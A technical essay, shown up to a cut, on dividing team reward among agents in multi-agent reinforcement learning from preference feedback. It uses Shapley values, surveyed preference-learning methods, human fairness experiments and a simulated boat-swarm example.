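Additivity can fail at the labelling stage. If the evaluator marks a boat as poor for breaking either of two rules, a boat that breaks both gets the same label as a boat that breaks one. If we instead train a separate model on each rule and add their scores, the boat that breaks both scores worse. This guarantees additivity, but the balance between the two rules then depends on the arbitrary scale of each model's scores.

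### Asking which team did better

Other methods put different questions to the evaluator. For two runs of 300 steps by five boats, the amount of work varies enormously.

| Question | Answers needed | What the answers leave undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Which run was better? | 1 | How to divide the score among the boats |
| Which boats were good and which were poor? | 10 | Which run was better, and where zero lies |
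| Which of these two boats did more, for every pair at every step? | 6,000 | Where zero lies at each step |
| In which run did this boat do better? (asked about each boat) | 5 | How one boat's score compares with another's |

A single judgement of the whole team takes the least effort to collect, and it addresses what the designer cares about. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that when agents share an objective, preferences naturally apply to their joint behaviour. They add that many tasks don't divide into meaningful subtasks, and that even when one does, the agents may not be able to reach a good solution by dividing it that way. If the evaluator compares complete runs by the agents being trained, the designer doesn't have to decide in advance what each agent should do.

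They tried this with pairs of small language models that wrote summaries, programmed, called software tools and planned trips. In the programming task, one agent wrote a helper function and the other wrote a main function that called it. Fixed reward functions supplied the preferences, so the evaluator was again simulated. When the agents worked separately and were trained with a learned reward model, 61.0% of their programs passed the tests. The same kind of training on the true reward reached 71.3%, and untrained agents working in parallel reached 50.0%. Training on team preferences therefore achieved about half the improvement that training on the true reward did. The share was about nine-tenths for summaries and a third for tool calls.

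The choice of runs to compare made a large difference. When the agents' work was compared with solutions from a model that saw all the information, the share of passing programs dropped to 20.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the information gap, since an agent can't learn to imitate decisions that depend on something it never sees. Fresh comparisons also raised the pass rate, from 46.4% with eighty pairs collected before training to 59.7% with the same number collected in four rounds.

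A team-level answer still has to be turned into a training signal for individual agents. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAPT, which uses two linked Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to learn how the preference depends on time and on cooperation between agents. MAPT represents the team's score as a weighted sum over agents and time steps. The weights resemble a division of credit, but the model was trained without labels for how much credit each agent deserved.

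Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, leave out the reward model. They worry that training it separately can introduce errors, which the policy then learns from. Their method relies on an identity from reinforcement learning:

reward now = value of the team's present action − discounted value of the next state

O-MAPL puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward. Fitting the preferences then trains the value functions directly, and the policies follow from those. To get a policy for each agent, O-MAPL builds the team's value as a weighted sum of individual values, because more flexible combinations tended to overfit when data were limited and because the sum keeps the fitting problem convex, so it has no false optima. O-MAPL beat earlier methods on battles from the video game StarCraft II and on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different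 agents. The preferences came from rule-based programs and language models.

The individual values help each agent choose its actions. They are trained only so that their combination explains the evaluator's choices between teams, so they are not Shapley credits.

### Ranking agents against each other

If a verdict on the team is too coarse, the evaluator can say which agents did most. Kang, Lee and Yun (2024), in *DPM*, combined comparisons of whole runs with comparisons of individual agents' contributions. They used language models to supply the answers, which makes the amount of work more bearable. For two runs of T steps by N agents, the number of comparisons between agents is

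2T × N(N − 1)/2

and that is the source of the 6,000 in the table. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, object to this cost, and also to the detailed written description that DPM needs for each environment.

In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained teams of two to four simulated robots to pass through a doorway, herd sheep or collect balls. Robots left and rejoined mid-task because their batteries ran down. At each step, a model that handles both images and text received the camera views of two robots and judged which robot was contributing more to the team. It made each comparison twice, with the order of the robots reversed, because such models tend to favour an option for its position. A Bradley–Terry fit then combined the answers into a score for each robot.

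Relative judgements are probably easier than absolute ones. When the same model gave each robot a number between 0 and 1 instead of ranking them, learning was unstable and the results were worse overall. The rankings were also fairly consistent, with only 9% of triples forming a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), compared with 25% for random answers. Rankings from the two strongest models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, matched those from a detailed hand-written reward more than 70% of the time. Errors were most common when all the robots were facing a wall. The trained robots succeeded in more than 47% of attempts at each of the three tasks and more than 70% at herding sheep, while every rival method stayed below 50% on all three tasks.

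Wang and colleagues prove that their scores approach the Shapley values, apart from an added constant, if the model's latent preferences are the Shapley values. This condition assumes most of what we want to know. They offer the result as a way to interpret the scores and don't claim that the condition holds in practice.

The missing constant doesn't affect the result in MARS-RA, because the last step converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Each robot's share is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all active robots, so credits of 2, 2 and 0 become shares of 47%, 47% and 6%. The shares total 1 whether the team succeeds or fails, so they satisfy efficiency only by coincidence. They also violate the dummy axiom, because every active robot gets a positive share, even one that does nothing.

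This matters less than it would in the boats' training, because each robot gets a bonus when its share rises and a deduction when it falls, rather than the share itself as a reward. The share is set to zero at the end of an episode, so the bonuses and deductions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting share. In a stable environment, the shares can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

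### Giving each agent its own expert

Ranking agents assumes that they are comparable. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, argue that agents with different roles are not. In one of their tasks, a stationary agent announces which landmark is the target and a second agent moves to it. Asking which of the two behaved better makes little sense because they do different jobs. They also object to judging the team as a whole, because an evaluator who has to follow attackers, defenders and supporters at once is likely to make mistakes.

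The Shapley value avoids the first objection because it compares what agents add to a common score rather than their behaviour. An evaluator who ranks the agents by watching them has no such common measure. If the speaker and the listener score 0 alone and 10 together, each gets 5, however different their jobs are.

In MAGPIE, the method Mu and colleagues propose, every agent has its own expert. The expert compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the one in which that agent did better. A separate reward model learns from each expert's answers, and the algorithm trains the team on the sum of the models' outputs. The feedback is therefore about individuals, but the agents share one reward, and a standard method for dividing team values has to estimate how much each agent contributed. The efficiency axiom holds trivially here, because the team's reward is defined as the sum of the individual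 rewards and there is no separate judgement of the team for that sum to match.

Adding the models' outputs is hard to justify because they may be on different scales. Mu and colleagues show that comparisons determine each expert's reward only up to an added constant and a positive multiplier. Their later proof uses the same multiplier for all the agents, but separate experts' multipliers may differ. Suppose a change lowers the speaker's reward by 2 points and raises the listener's by 1, so the true total falls by 1. If the listener's model triples the reward scale, the learned total rises by 1, and training encourages a change that hurts the team.

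The proof also assumes that any behavior an expert approves of in one agent improves the team's result. Mu and colleagues add a penalty during training to discourage conflicts between the expert's approval and the team's result. Their experiments used hand-written rules in place of experts. In three small benchmark tasks and a simulated phone factory, the trained teams did about as well as teams trained on the true reward, though slightly worse in the task where three identical agents spread out over landmarks. These results support the method when each expert's criteria suit the team's goal, as the rules were written to do.

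Kou and colleagues built data in which this assumption fails. They randomly assigned each unit in StarCraft battles a good, medium or poor policy, so a winning team could contain weak units and a losing team strong ones. In one comparison of two runs with five units, the team did better in the first, but two of the units had the better policy in the second. Learning only from the preference about the whole team would push those two towards their worse behaviour.

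Their remedy is to ask in which run the team did better, and to ask the same about each unit. A pair of five-agent runs therefore takes six answers. The algorithm gives more weight to imitating the strong units in the preferred run and to moving away from the weak units in the other. Reversing the weights this way raised the average return from 6.8 to 9.5 in one battle of eight units against nine. When they applied MAPT to another battle, its predicted rewards did not reproduce the true ones.

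The conflicts were deliberate, so the experiment shows that team and individual preferences can disagree, but not how often. The individual labels also came from the general quality of each unit's policy, which can differ from the unit's contribution because a strong unit can get in its team's way and a weak one can be useful as a decoy.

Evaluators can also comment in ordinary language. In M3HF, a 2025 method, training pauses at intervals so that people of varying expertise can comment on the team. A language model identifies which agents each comment concerns and turns it into a reward using ready-made templates, and the algorithm adjusts the feedback's weight according to how well the agents then perform. With a comment such as "2 and 4 both went after the same attacker", an evaluator can single out a pair of boats, which isn't possible with a good or poor label. Such a comment points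 to a two-boat dividend in the Shapley calculation, but the language model has to guess how large the fault was and how to split it.

### How people divide credit themselves

An evaluator could also divide the points among the agents directly. The result would resemble a Shapley value if people's sense of fairness follows the axioms, and experiments have tested whether it does.

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked outside observers to divide money among three other people. In each session, three participants were recipients and the rest were decision makers. The recipients answered a quiz and earned baskets of fictitious objects, and different combinations of baskets were worth different amounts. The decision makers saw the value of every combination, but not how anyone had done on the quiz. Over seven rounds, each with a new table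 of values, they divided the value of all three baskets together. One randomly chosen decision determined what the recipients received. The decision makers' own pay didn't depend on their choices, so they had no reason to be anything but fair.

In one of two variations, the recipients got the same baskets by chance, with no quiz. In the other, the recipients were fictional musicians. As a trio they earn $900, while musicians 1 and 2 would earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 would earn $600, and 2 and 3 would earn $400. None of them can perform alone. The Shapley values for musicians 1, 2 and 3 are $400, $300 and $200.

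On average, the choices compared with the axioms as follows:

- Efficiency held by design, because the decision makers had to hand out the whole amount.
- Symmetry held. Nearly everyone split the money equally when the recipients were interchangeable.
- Additivity held.
- The dummy axiom clearly failed. People gave money to recipients who added nothing to any combination.

Together, the first three imply that each person's payment is a mixture of an equal share and the Shapley value, the same family of rules that comes from weakening the dummy axiom. In the quiz version, the best fit put a weight of about 37% on the Shapley value, and this one parameter explained more than 97% of the variation in the average choices. The same weight would give the musicians $337, $300 and $263. Removing the quiz hardly changed the weight. In the version with the musicians, it was about 55%, which gives roughly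 $355, $300 and $245.

So the observers took account of what each group could achieve, but they also moved the shares closer to equal. They may have done this out of kindness to people, in which case an evaluator scoring boats would have less reason to do it. We can't tell from the quiz or the musicians, because the recipients were always human.

How strongly the evidence supports additivity depends on the games tested. In the tables that de Clippel and Rozen used, a recipient alone was worth nothing. d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, varied what single players were worth. They hired online workers to divide 60 pieces of gold among three fictional video-game players, and analysed 75 people's answers in one experiment and 74 in another. The form required workers to divide all the gold, so efficiency again held by design.

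Their participants gave far more weight to what players could earn alone than the Shapley value does. For example, two games both had Shapley values of 30 for A and 15 each for B and C. In the first, A earned 40 alone, B and C earned 10 each alone, and every pair earned 60. In the second, A earned 15 alone and the others nothing, while the pairs with A earned 45 and the pair without A earned 30. Fourteen people chose a split close to 40, 10 and 10 in the first game, but only three did in the second. In every game of this experiment, at least 25 of the 75 people chose equal shares.

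The second experiment used games designed so that solo earnings would mislead people. In one game, A earns 2 alone, and B and C each earn nothing alone. A and B together earn 40, A and C earn 10, B and C earn 12, and all three earn 60. The Shapley value is 25 each for A and B and 10 for C, because B is as useful as A when working with others. In this and similar games, most answers lay between an equal split and giving everything to A. People favored A for its small advantage in solo earnings and treated B and C alike. Across the games, the answers violated additivity and the dummy axiom but supported weaker conditions about credit rising with contribution.

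This makes it risky to rely on people to assign Shapley credits by instinct. In the three-boat game, boat C does harm alone but helps when it joins both of the others, so an evaluator who gives extra weight to solo performance would mark it down. Good and poor labels may have the same bias, because a boat's steering is easier to see than what it enables the others to do. For a Shapley division, it is safer to ask people how well groups did and use the formula to divide the credit.

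## Giving a value to groups of agents the evaluator never saw

The Shapley formula needs scores for 31 groups of boats besides the full team that the evaluator judges. For each group, we first produce some behaviour, usually by running the simulator with the other boats absent, and then score that behaviour with a reward model trained on the evaluator's comparisons.

Kim and colleagues needed neither step because their evaluator labelled boats directly. The boat scores and credits below are made-up examples set in their simulation.

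### What an absent boat does

Somebody has to program the absence, and each option measures something different.

| The absent boat | What the credit measures |
|---|---|
| is not in the water | what the team gains from having the boat |
| takes a fixed default action | what its steering adds to a boat on autopilot |
| steers at random | what its policy adds to an untrained boat |
| draws another action from its own policy | whether this action was better than its usual choice |
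| runs an older policy | what it has learned since then |
| is not in the water, and the others retrain | how much a team built without it would lack |

Removing an agent comes closest to the textbook cooperative game. This would work in Kim and colleagues' simulator, where a boat already drops out of a run if it hits the island or loses its last unit of life. Many other programs need data from a fixed number of agents, so researchers often leave the agent in place and replace its actions.

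*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes one version of this idea, the "wonderful life utility". The paper sets an agent's variables to zero and interprets the change in the result as the change if the agent "had never existed". That interpretation doesn't suit a boat, because zero is the steering command for holding course and a boat can't control its speed. An "absent" boat would sail straight on at 25 knots and wear down any attacker that came within range. The boats start out facing in random directions, and the island fills about a fifth of the horizon from their starting points, so about one absent boat in five would hit the island within 13 seconds. Others would sail into the attackers' path. If the default were a constant left turn, the boat would circle near its starting point and keep guarding the water there, unless it hit the island.

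Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, tested three rules for replacing absent agents in trained teams: the absent agents stood still, moved at random, or copied the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. In one task, Harvest, six agents pick apples and lose a tree for good if they strip it. Changing the rule from standing still to copying changed an agent's credit by 73.1 reward units on average, and changing it from moving at random to copying changed the credit by 20.5. These differences are large compared with the whole team's reward of about 450, or 75 per agent.

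Heuillet and colleagues recommend standing still as the most faithful rule for absent agents. They argue that agents moving at random lower the credits by doing damage, such as stripping trees. A different explanation follows from the efficiency axiom, under which exact credits always add up to the full team's score minus the empty team's score. The full team has no absent agents, so its score is the same under every rule. If the credits are lower overall when absent agents move at random, the empty team must have scored higher. Agents moving at random probably pick some apples by accident, while agents standing still pick none. Both sets of credits can be correct, because they measure contributions from different starting points. The copying rule has a separate problem, which is that an empty team has no agent to copy.

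*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* takes the agent's own habits as the starting point. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, a method that compares the critic's estimate for the action an agent took with the average estimate over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. The other agents' actions stay fixed. Suppose a boat turns left with probability 0.2, holds its course with probability 0.5 and turns right with probability 0.3, and the critic's estimates for the three are 4, 6 and 10. The average is

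0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.8

so turning right earns +3.2, holding course −0.8 and turning left −2.8. Weighted by their probabilities, these credits average zero, and they would do so for any policy, good or bad. This suits a policy update, which has to compare a boat's actions with each other. It can't tell us which boat earned the team's score, because every boat's average credit is zero.

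We could extend the idea to groups by averaging over the policies of all the absent boats at once. The empty group's score would then be the team's average result from that situation, and the credits would add up to the amount by which the result of the team's present action exceeds this average. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also compares the agent's action with its average action, and calls this reward the aristocrat utility. Under mild approximations, it gives the agent the clearest signal of any difference reward, although a fixed default is easier to compute.

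COMA needs no extra simulations, whereas an ordinary difference reward needs one for each agent. But its averaged baseline is only as accurate as the critic's estimates for actions the agent didn't take. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that the baseline is accurate only if the agent has tried every action often enough in that state during training. A well-trained boat rarely turns away from an attacker, so the critic has few examples of what happens when it does.

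Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also use the critic, but to value whole groups. They replace every absent agent's action with a default and calculate Shapley values from the critic's estimates, without running new episodes. In both methods, an agent is absent for only one step, because the critic's estimate assumes that everybody follows the usual policy afterwards. For a boat, one step lasts one second and allows a turn of at most 11.25 degrees. Using "hold course" as the default action produces very different credits depending on whether it lasts for one second or the whole run.

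When an older policy stands in for the absent boats, the credits add up to the team's improvement since that version. A boat that was excellent from the start and hasn't changed gets zero. The practical advantage is that the absent boats behave in ways their teammates have met before.

Retraining takes the most computation. Five boats form 30 groups besides the full team and the empty one, so training a policy for each would take 3 billion steps at the 100 million that Kim and colleagues used for their original policy. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) consider retraining a single agent that loses part of its observations. They object that the new policy may fail to converge, and that even a successful one solves a different problem and may have little to do with how the original agent would have behaved.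 The same objection applies to the boats if we want to credit the policies we have, but it matters less if we are deciding how many boats to buy.

### Swapping agents instead of removing them

Some teams have a fixed size. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of football, where nobody observes a team of 12. It defines an agent's Exchange Value as the expected change in the team's score when that agent replaces a randomly chosen other agent, so every comparison is between groups of the same size.

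If all group sizes are possible, the Exchange Value follows directly from the Shapley value:

exchange value = n / (n − 1) × (Shapley value − v(N) / n)

The earlier three-boat game had Shapley credits of 2, 2 and 0 and a team score of 4, so its Exchange Values are 1, 1 and −2. The boats rank in the same order, but Exchange Values add up to zero whatever the team scored. They still satisfy symmetry and additivity, but not efficiency or the dummy axiom. The third boat adds nothing to any group, yet it gets −2 because it takes the place of boats that would have added something.

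When only some team sizes are possible, the Shapley value is undefined, but we can still average the effects of swapping agents at the sizes that occur. Suppose a designer has trained eight boats and always sends five. The evaluator can watch any of the 56 possible teams at full strength. If the designer had trained only five boats, there would be none to swap in.

### A case in which two rules reverse the ranking

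Two boats face three attackers, and the score is the number of attackers they stop. Two attackers approach from the north, one behind the other, and boat A happens to start out facing them. It holds its course and stops both. The third attacker comes from the south, and boat B has to turn round to stop it.

| Boats taking part | Score if absent boats are removed | Score if absent boats hold their course |
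|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 |
| **A's credit** | 2 | 0 |
| **B's credit** | 1 | 1 |

Removing absent boats gives A twice as much credit as B. If absent boats hold their course instead, A gets no credit, because it would have stopped both attackers even on autopilot. Each division satisfies all four axioms for its own column of scores, so the axioms don't determine which one to use.

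The choice matters a lot for ranking the boats but much less for training A. If A had turned away and missed both attackers, its credit would have dropped by 2 under either rule, from 2 to 0 or from 0 to −2, so training would favour holding course in both cases. Leave-one-out credit always rises and falls with the team's score in this way, and *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* shows that this holds for any fixed default.

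The Shapley value lacks this guarantee, and the absence rule can make the problem worse. For example, if an absent B holds its course and cuts across A's bow, A does best in the group with A alone by giving way, even though the real B never behaves like that.

### The same dispute over missing features

People who explain the predictions of machine-learning models have argued about a similar choice for years. They treat the model's input features as the players. If a model predicts the progress of a patient's diabetes from age, blood pressure and other measurements, the Shapley value divides the prediction among those measurements. But most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so "we must specify a convention for depriving the model of feature information", as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) puts it. Leave-one-out credit and the Banzhaf value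 also need such a convention.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the conventions for handling missing features give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless. In one of their examples, a model calculates y² and ignores a second feature, x. In almost all the data, x is 1 and y is equally often 1 or 2, so the average prediction is about 2.5. In one rare case, x and y are both 5 and the prediction is 25, about 22.5 above average. A common convention averages the predictions over all cases that match the known features. Knowing either x or y is then enough to identify the rare case, so each feature gets half the difference, about 11.25, even though the model never uses x. If missing features take fixed reference values instead, x gets zero.

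The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to real diabetes data. The model used only three of the ten features, but the averaging convention also gave credit to the other seven.

No axiom failed in either example. The dummy axiom holds for the table of scores, where x does raise the score. Sundararajan and Najmi wanted the axiom to hold for the model, so they recommend fixed reference values. But *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes how fixed values can create unrealistic combinations of features and so produce misleading credits. A boat that sails straight through a battle is one such combination. Averaging over matching cases keeps the combinations realistic but credits features with no influence.

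Beechey and colleagues show that Shapley values can depend on behaviour that nobody observes. In their example, a self-driving car turns right at a junction where a road sign shows a direction and a distance. One version of the car uses only the direction and picks a side at random without it. Another turns right if it can read either part of the sign. Both behave identically when the whole sign is visible, but the direction gets all the credit for the turn (0.5) in the first version, while direction and distance get 0.25 each in the second. Similarly, two swarms could sail identical courses with every boat present but behave quite differently with one missing, and comparing full-team runs could not tell them apart.

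If we deleted a boat's track from a recorded run and gave the rest to the reward model, to avoid running the simulator again, the other boats would still be moving as if the deleted boat were there. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) found the equivalent mistake in previous work that hid features from an agent's value function without changing the agent's behaviour. They give the example of a noughts-and-crosses player that always draws against a perfect opponent. Its value function predicts a draw in every position, so every square gets zero credit, including the two that show where it has to block. When they worked out how the player would move without seeing those two squares, and how much worse it would do, the squares got credit.

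The comparison with features is limited because a group of agents can be tested directly. A simulator can run three boats to see whether they hold the island, but there may be no right answer to what a diabetes model would predict without blood pressure.

### What comparisons of teams can determine

Even if we choose removal and run all 32 groups, we still need the reward model to score the runs, and the evaluator's comparisons determine only differences between scores. Adding a constant c to every group's score, including the empty group's, doesn't change any boat's credit, because each marginal contribution is one score minus another and c cancels.

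If we set the empty group's score to 0 by convention and take the other scores from the reward model, every score except the empty group's includes c. A boat's contribution when it joins the empty group then rises by c, while its other contributions stay the same. The Shapley formula gives that contribution a weight of 1/n, so each boat gets an extra c/n. With c = 10, the three-boat credits of 2, 2 and 0 become 5.33, 5.33 and 3.33, and training would reward boat C, whose credit should be 0. We can avoid this by using the same reward model to score the empty group, which leaves the island undefended.

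That works only if the reward model scores groups of different sizes on the same scale, which it can't learn from comparisons between five-boat runs. A model that adds 10 points for every boat in the water would fit those comparisons just as well, because both runs in a pair would get the same extra 50, but it would make every boat's credit 10 points too high. Any error that depends only on the number of boats changes all the credits equally, so it shifts the total and the zero point but leaves the differences between boats correct. If the error depends on which boats are missing, the differences can be wrong too.

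Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, explain that preferences give information about differences between runs, so the two runs in a pair have to differ in any feature we want to value, however often that feature appears. If boat 5 takes part in every run, comparisons can show whether it sailed well, but not what its presence is worth.

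A related limit applies to rewards inferred from behaviour instead of comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that observing an optimal policy leaves the reward effectively unconstrained in most of the states the policy never visits. A swarm of boats that always sails at full strength never visits any state with a boat missing.

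The size of the scores depends on the evaluator's consistency. We can write the Bradley–Terry formula as

P(the evaluator prefers the second run) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R₂ − R₁)))

where β is high for an evaluator who nearly always picks the better run and low for one who often picks the worse. The answers reveal only the product β × (R₂ − R₁). If the second run is 2 points better, an evaluator with β = 1 picks it 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. A standard reward model, which has no separate β, will learn a gap of 2 from the first evaluator's answers and a gap of 1 from the second's.

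With a single evaluator, this scaling multiplies all the credits by the same number, so their order doesn't change and a credit of zero stays zero. With two evaluators, the learned scores can end up on different scales, as they can with Mu and colleagues' separate experts. If one evaluator judges safety with a β of 0.5 and another judges defence with a β of 1, adding their learned scores gives safety half its proper weight, only because the first evaluator was less consistent. To set the relative weights of safety and defence, somebody has to compare runs that trade one against the other.

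### How much variety the comparisons need

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that comparisons of runs from the equilibrium policies alone are not enough to find one.

The proof uses two small games. One player chooses a₁ or a₂ and wants a low score, while the other chooses b₁ or b₂ and wants a high one.

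| Moves | Score in game 1 | Score in game 2 | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and b₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| a₂ and b₁ | 1 | 0 | no |
| a₁ and b₂ | 0 | 1 | no |
| a₂ and b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

The equilibrium is a₁ and b₁ in the first game and a₂ and b₂ in the second. The data contain both equilibria, but they score the same in both games, so an evaluator who compares them can only pick at random, and no number of comparisons will show which game the players are in. The games differ in the result when one player changes its move and the other doesn't.

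The second half of the theorem is that an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium if the comparisons cover the equilibrium and every change of policy by a single agent. Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in known features, and their algorithm is too slow for practical use.

The experiments used simpler methods and simulated preferences. The clearest result came from Overcooked, in which two agents prepare food in a small kitchen. Training on comparisons between expert runs alone gave an average return of 3.4. Replacing a quarter of those runs with random behaviour raised it to 35.3, and replacing another quarter with runs that paired an expert with a less trained partner raised it to 221.8. Variety mattered less in other tasks. The choice of data made almost no difference when agents had to spread out over landmarks, and a larger share of expert runs helped more in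 a chase that required precise movement.

Sparse coverage also makes wrong labels more harmful. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who corrupts a fraction ε of the data. Their bound on the distance from equilibrium grows roughly in proportion to ε if the data cover everything, but to √ε if they cover only the equilibrium and changes to it by a single agent. When ε is 1%, √ε is 10%.

The theorem is about finding equilibria, which is a different problem from dividing credit. Even its negative half may not apply to the boats, because the players in the two games compete with each other, while the defenders share nearly all their reward and could count as a single decision-maker. Zhang and colleagues note that, for a single agent, data on the best policy are enough to learn it.

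Changing one agent's policy at a time can supply some of the scores that the Shapley value needs. If an absent boat holds its course, the group of the other four is the full team with one boat on a different policy. Data on the full team and these five changes then cover 6 of the 32 groups. If absent boats are removed instead, the same data cover only the full team, because no policy takes a boat out of the water. We would then have to add runs with one boat missing.

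### The other 26 groups

Leave-one-out credit needs only those 6 groups. The Shapley value puts a fifth of its weight on a boat's marginal contribution to the other four. The rest goes to marginal contributions that involve at least one of the 26 remaining groups, whose values the reward model has to extrapolate.

A mistake about one small group can change the credits noticeably. In the three-boat game, C alone scores −1. If the reward model gives that run a score of 2 but scores every other group correctly, including the pairs and the full team, C's credit rises from 0 to 1, while A's and B's each fall from 2 to 1.5.

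We can't detect such a mistake from the output alone. A graph network like Kim and colleagues' could probably process three boats as easily as five and produce a normal-looking score. The score may also depend on the wrong features. Zhang and colleagues observe that expert teams often follow a fixed pattern from the start of a run, and that a reward model can learn to recognise this pattern instead of the good result. A group of three that can't form the pattern would then score badly even if it held the island.

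Some parts of the score don't require a reward model. For example, the simulator records whether the island fell, whichever boats took part. The Shapley value is additive, so we can divide that part of the score separately and use the learned model only for the criteria that need human judgement.

For those criteria, the evaluator can judge some runs with boats missing. The instructions need to ask for a score of the result alone, as the Shapley formula requires, because a person who sees three boats face five attackers may give them credit for doing well while short-handed. Kim and colleagues' rule of one boat per attacker would also need a new definition, since three boats can't match five attackers.

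It helps to compare groups that differ by one boat. If five boats beat two every time, we learn only that the gap is large, because the evaluator would pick the five in 99.3% of pairs if the gap were 5 points and in practically all of them if it were 10. Groups one boat apart have closer scores, and the difference between those scores is the marginal contribution that the formula uses.

Covering every group this way is feasible only for small teams. Watching two 90-second runs takes three minutes, so ten comparisons for each of the 26 groups would take 13 hours. A team of ten boats has 1,013 such groups, which would take more than 500 hours. For larger teams, we would have to sample the groups. We can keep the sampled answers out of training and count how often the reward model predicts them for each group size. If it is right about 80% of the five-boat pairs but only half of the two-boat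 pairs, its scores for two-boat groups are no better than guesses.

A second check is to calculate the credits under two absence rules. Heuillet and colleagues did something close to this in Harvest, where one of the six agents had a credit near zero when absent agents stood still. When they removed that agent from the game, the team still earned about 450 and the other agents' credits hardly changed, so the conclusion that the agent was superfluous didn't depend on the rule. In the two-boat example, boat A's credit does depend on the rule, since it is 2 under one and 0 under the other. Taken together, the two credits show that the team needed a boat heading north but that A's steering added nothing.

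## The cost of the calculation and the ways to estimate it

A team of five boats has 32 groups to score, a team of ten has 1,024 and a team of twenty has 1,048,576. One run of each group isn't enough, because chance affects the result. If a group holds the island 85% of the time, 100 runs measure that rate with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. At 100 runs per group and up to 300 steps per run, the full table of scores takes at most this many simulator steps:

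| Boats | Groups | Simulator steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 960,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 31 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 31 billion |

A table for five boats would add about 1% to the 100 million steps of Kim and colleagues' original training, but a table for twenty would take over 300 times as many steps as that training. The designer would also need new tables as the policies changed.

### Why exact credits are expensive

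If we know nothing about where the scores come from, we have to score every group to get exact credits. The Shapley formula gives each group's score a nonzero weight, so the credits depend on any score we skip. But the weights can be tiny. In a team of twenty, changing the score of one group of ten boats by a whole point changes each member's credit by less than a millionth of a point. This is why good estimates can take relatively few scores.

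A short description of the scores doesn't always make Shapley values easy to calculate. Suppose each boat has a strength, and a group scores 1 if its strengths add up to at least some threshold and 0 otherwise. For twenty boats, 21 numbers describe all 1,048,576 scores. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that calculating exact Shapley values for games like this is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. An algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the length of the description would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

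### When single boats and pairs explain the score

Deng and Papadimitriou also found an easy case. If only single agents and pairs have dividends, each agent's credit is its own dividend plus half of every pair dividend it belongs to:

φᵢ = d(i) + ½ × (sum of d(ij) over all other agents j)

This follows because the members of a coalition share its dividend equally. Without the 3 points for covering every attacker, the earlier three-boat game has only single and pair dividends, and the credits are 2 − 1 = 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. A team of twenty has 20 single dividends and 190 pair dividends, so the calculation needs 210 numbers instead of about a million.

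We can get the same credits from even fewer groups. A boat adds its own dividend when it joins the empty group, and its own dividend plus all its pair dividends when it joins all the other boats. Its credit is the average of these two amounts. The designer needs only the empty group, the single boats, the groups with one boat missing and the full team, which is 42 groups for twenty boats. This shortcut is safe only if groups of three or more have no dividends of their own. With the 3 points restored, it gives A a credit of 2.5 instead of 2.

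Intra-agent feedback fits the form if a boat's conduct doesn't depend on which other boats are out. Inter-agent feedback fits if the evaluator adds up a penalty for each pair, such as 1 point per crossing, and a third boat doesn't change how a pair behaves. It doesn't fit if the evaluator takes off 1 point in total, however many pairs cross. If all three pairs among A, B and C would cross, each pair has a dividend of −1, but the trio scores −1 instead of −3, so the trio has a dividend of +2.

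Intra-team feedback usually doesn't fit. Suppose the score counts the attackers that at least one boat is chasing, and boats A, B and C would all chase the same attacker. Any group of one or more of these boats scores 1, so the dividend is +1 for each boat, −1 for each pair and +1 for the trio.

Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) extend the idea beyond pairs in *Shapley Meets DCOP*. They assume that the team's score is a sum of local scores, each depending on the actions of a few agents. An agent's marginal contribution then depends only on which of its neighbours (the agents that share a local score with it) are present. If twenty boats in a ring each have four neighbours, calculating each boat's credit takes 2⁴ = 16 marginal contributions, or 320 for the whole team. The weights are the same as in a five-player game, because the order in which the other fifteen boats join makes no difference.

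This method divides the score of one combined action at a time and holds the remaining agents' actions fixed. Over a whole run, the boats also react to each other. Kim and colleagues' boats start within 400 m of each other and have a sensor range of 1.5 km, so a boat's neighbours could include the whole team, in which case the method would not reduce the amount of calculation.

### Sampling joining orders

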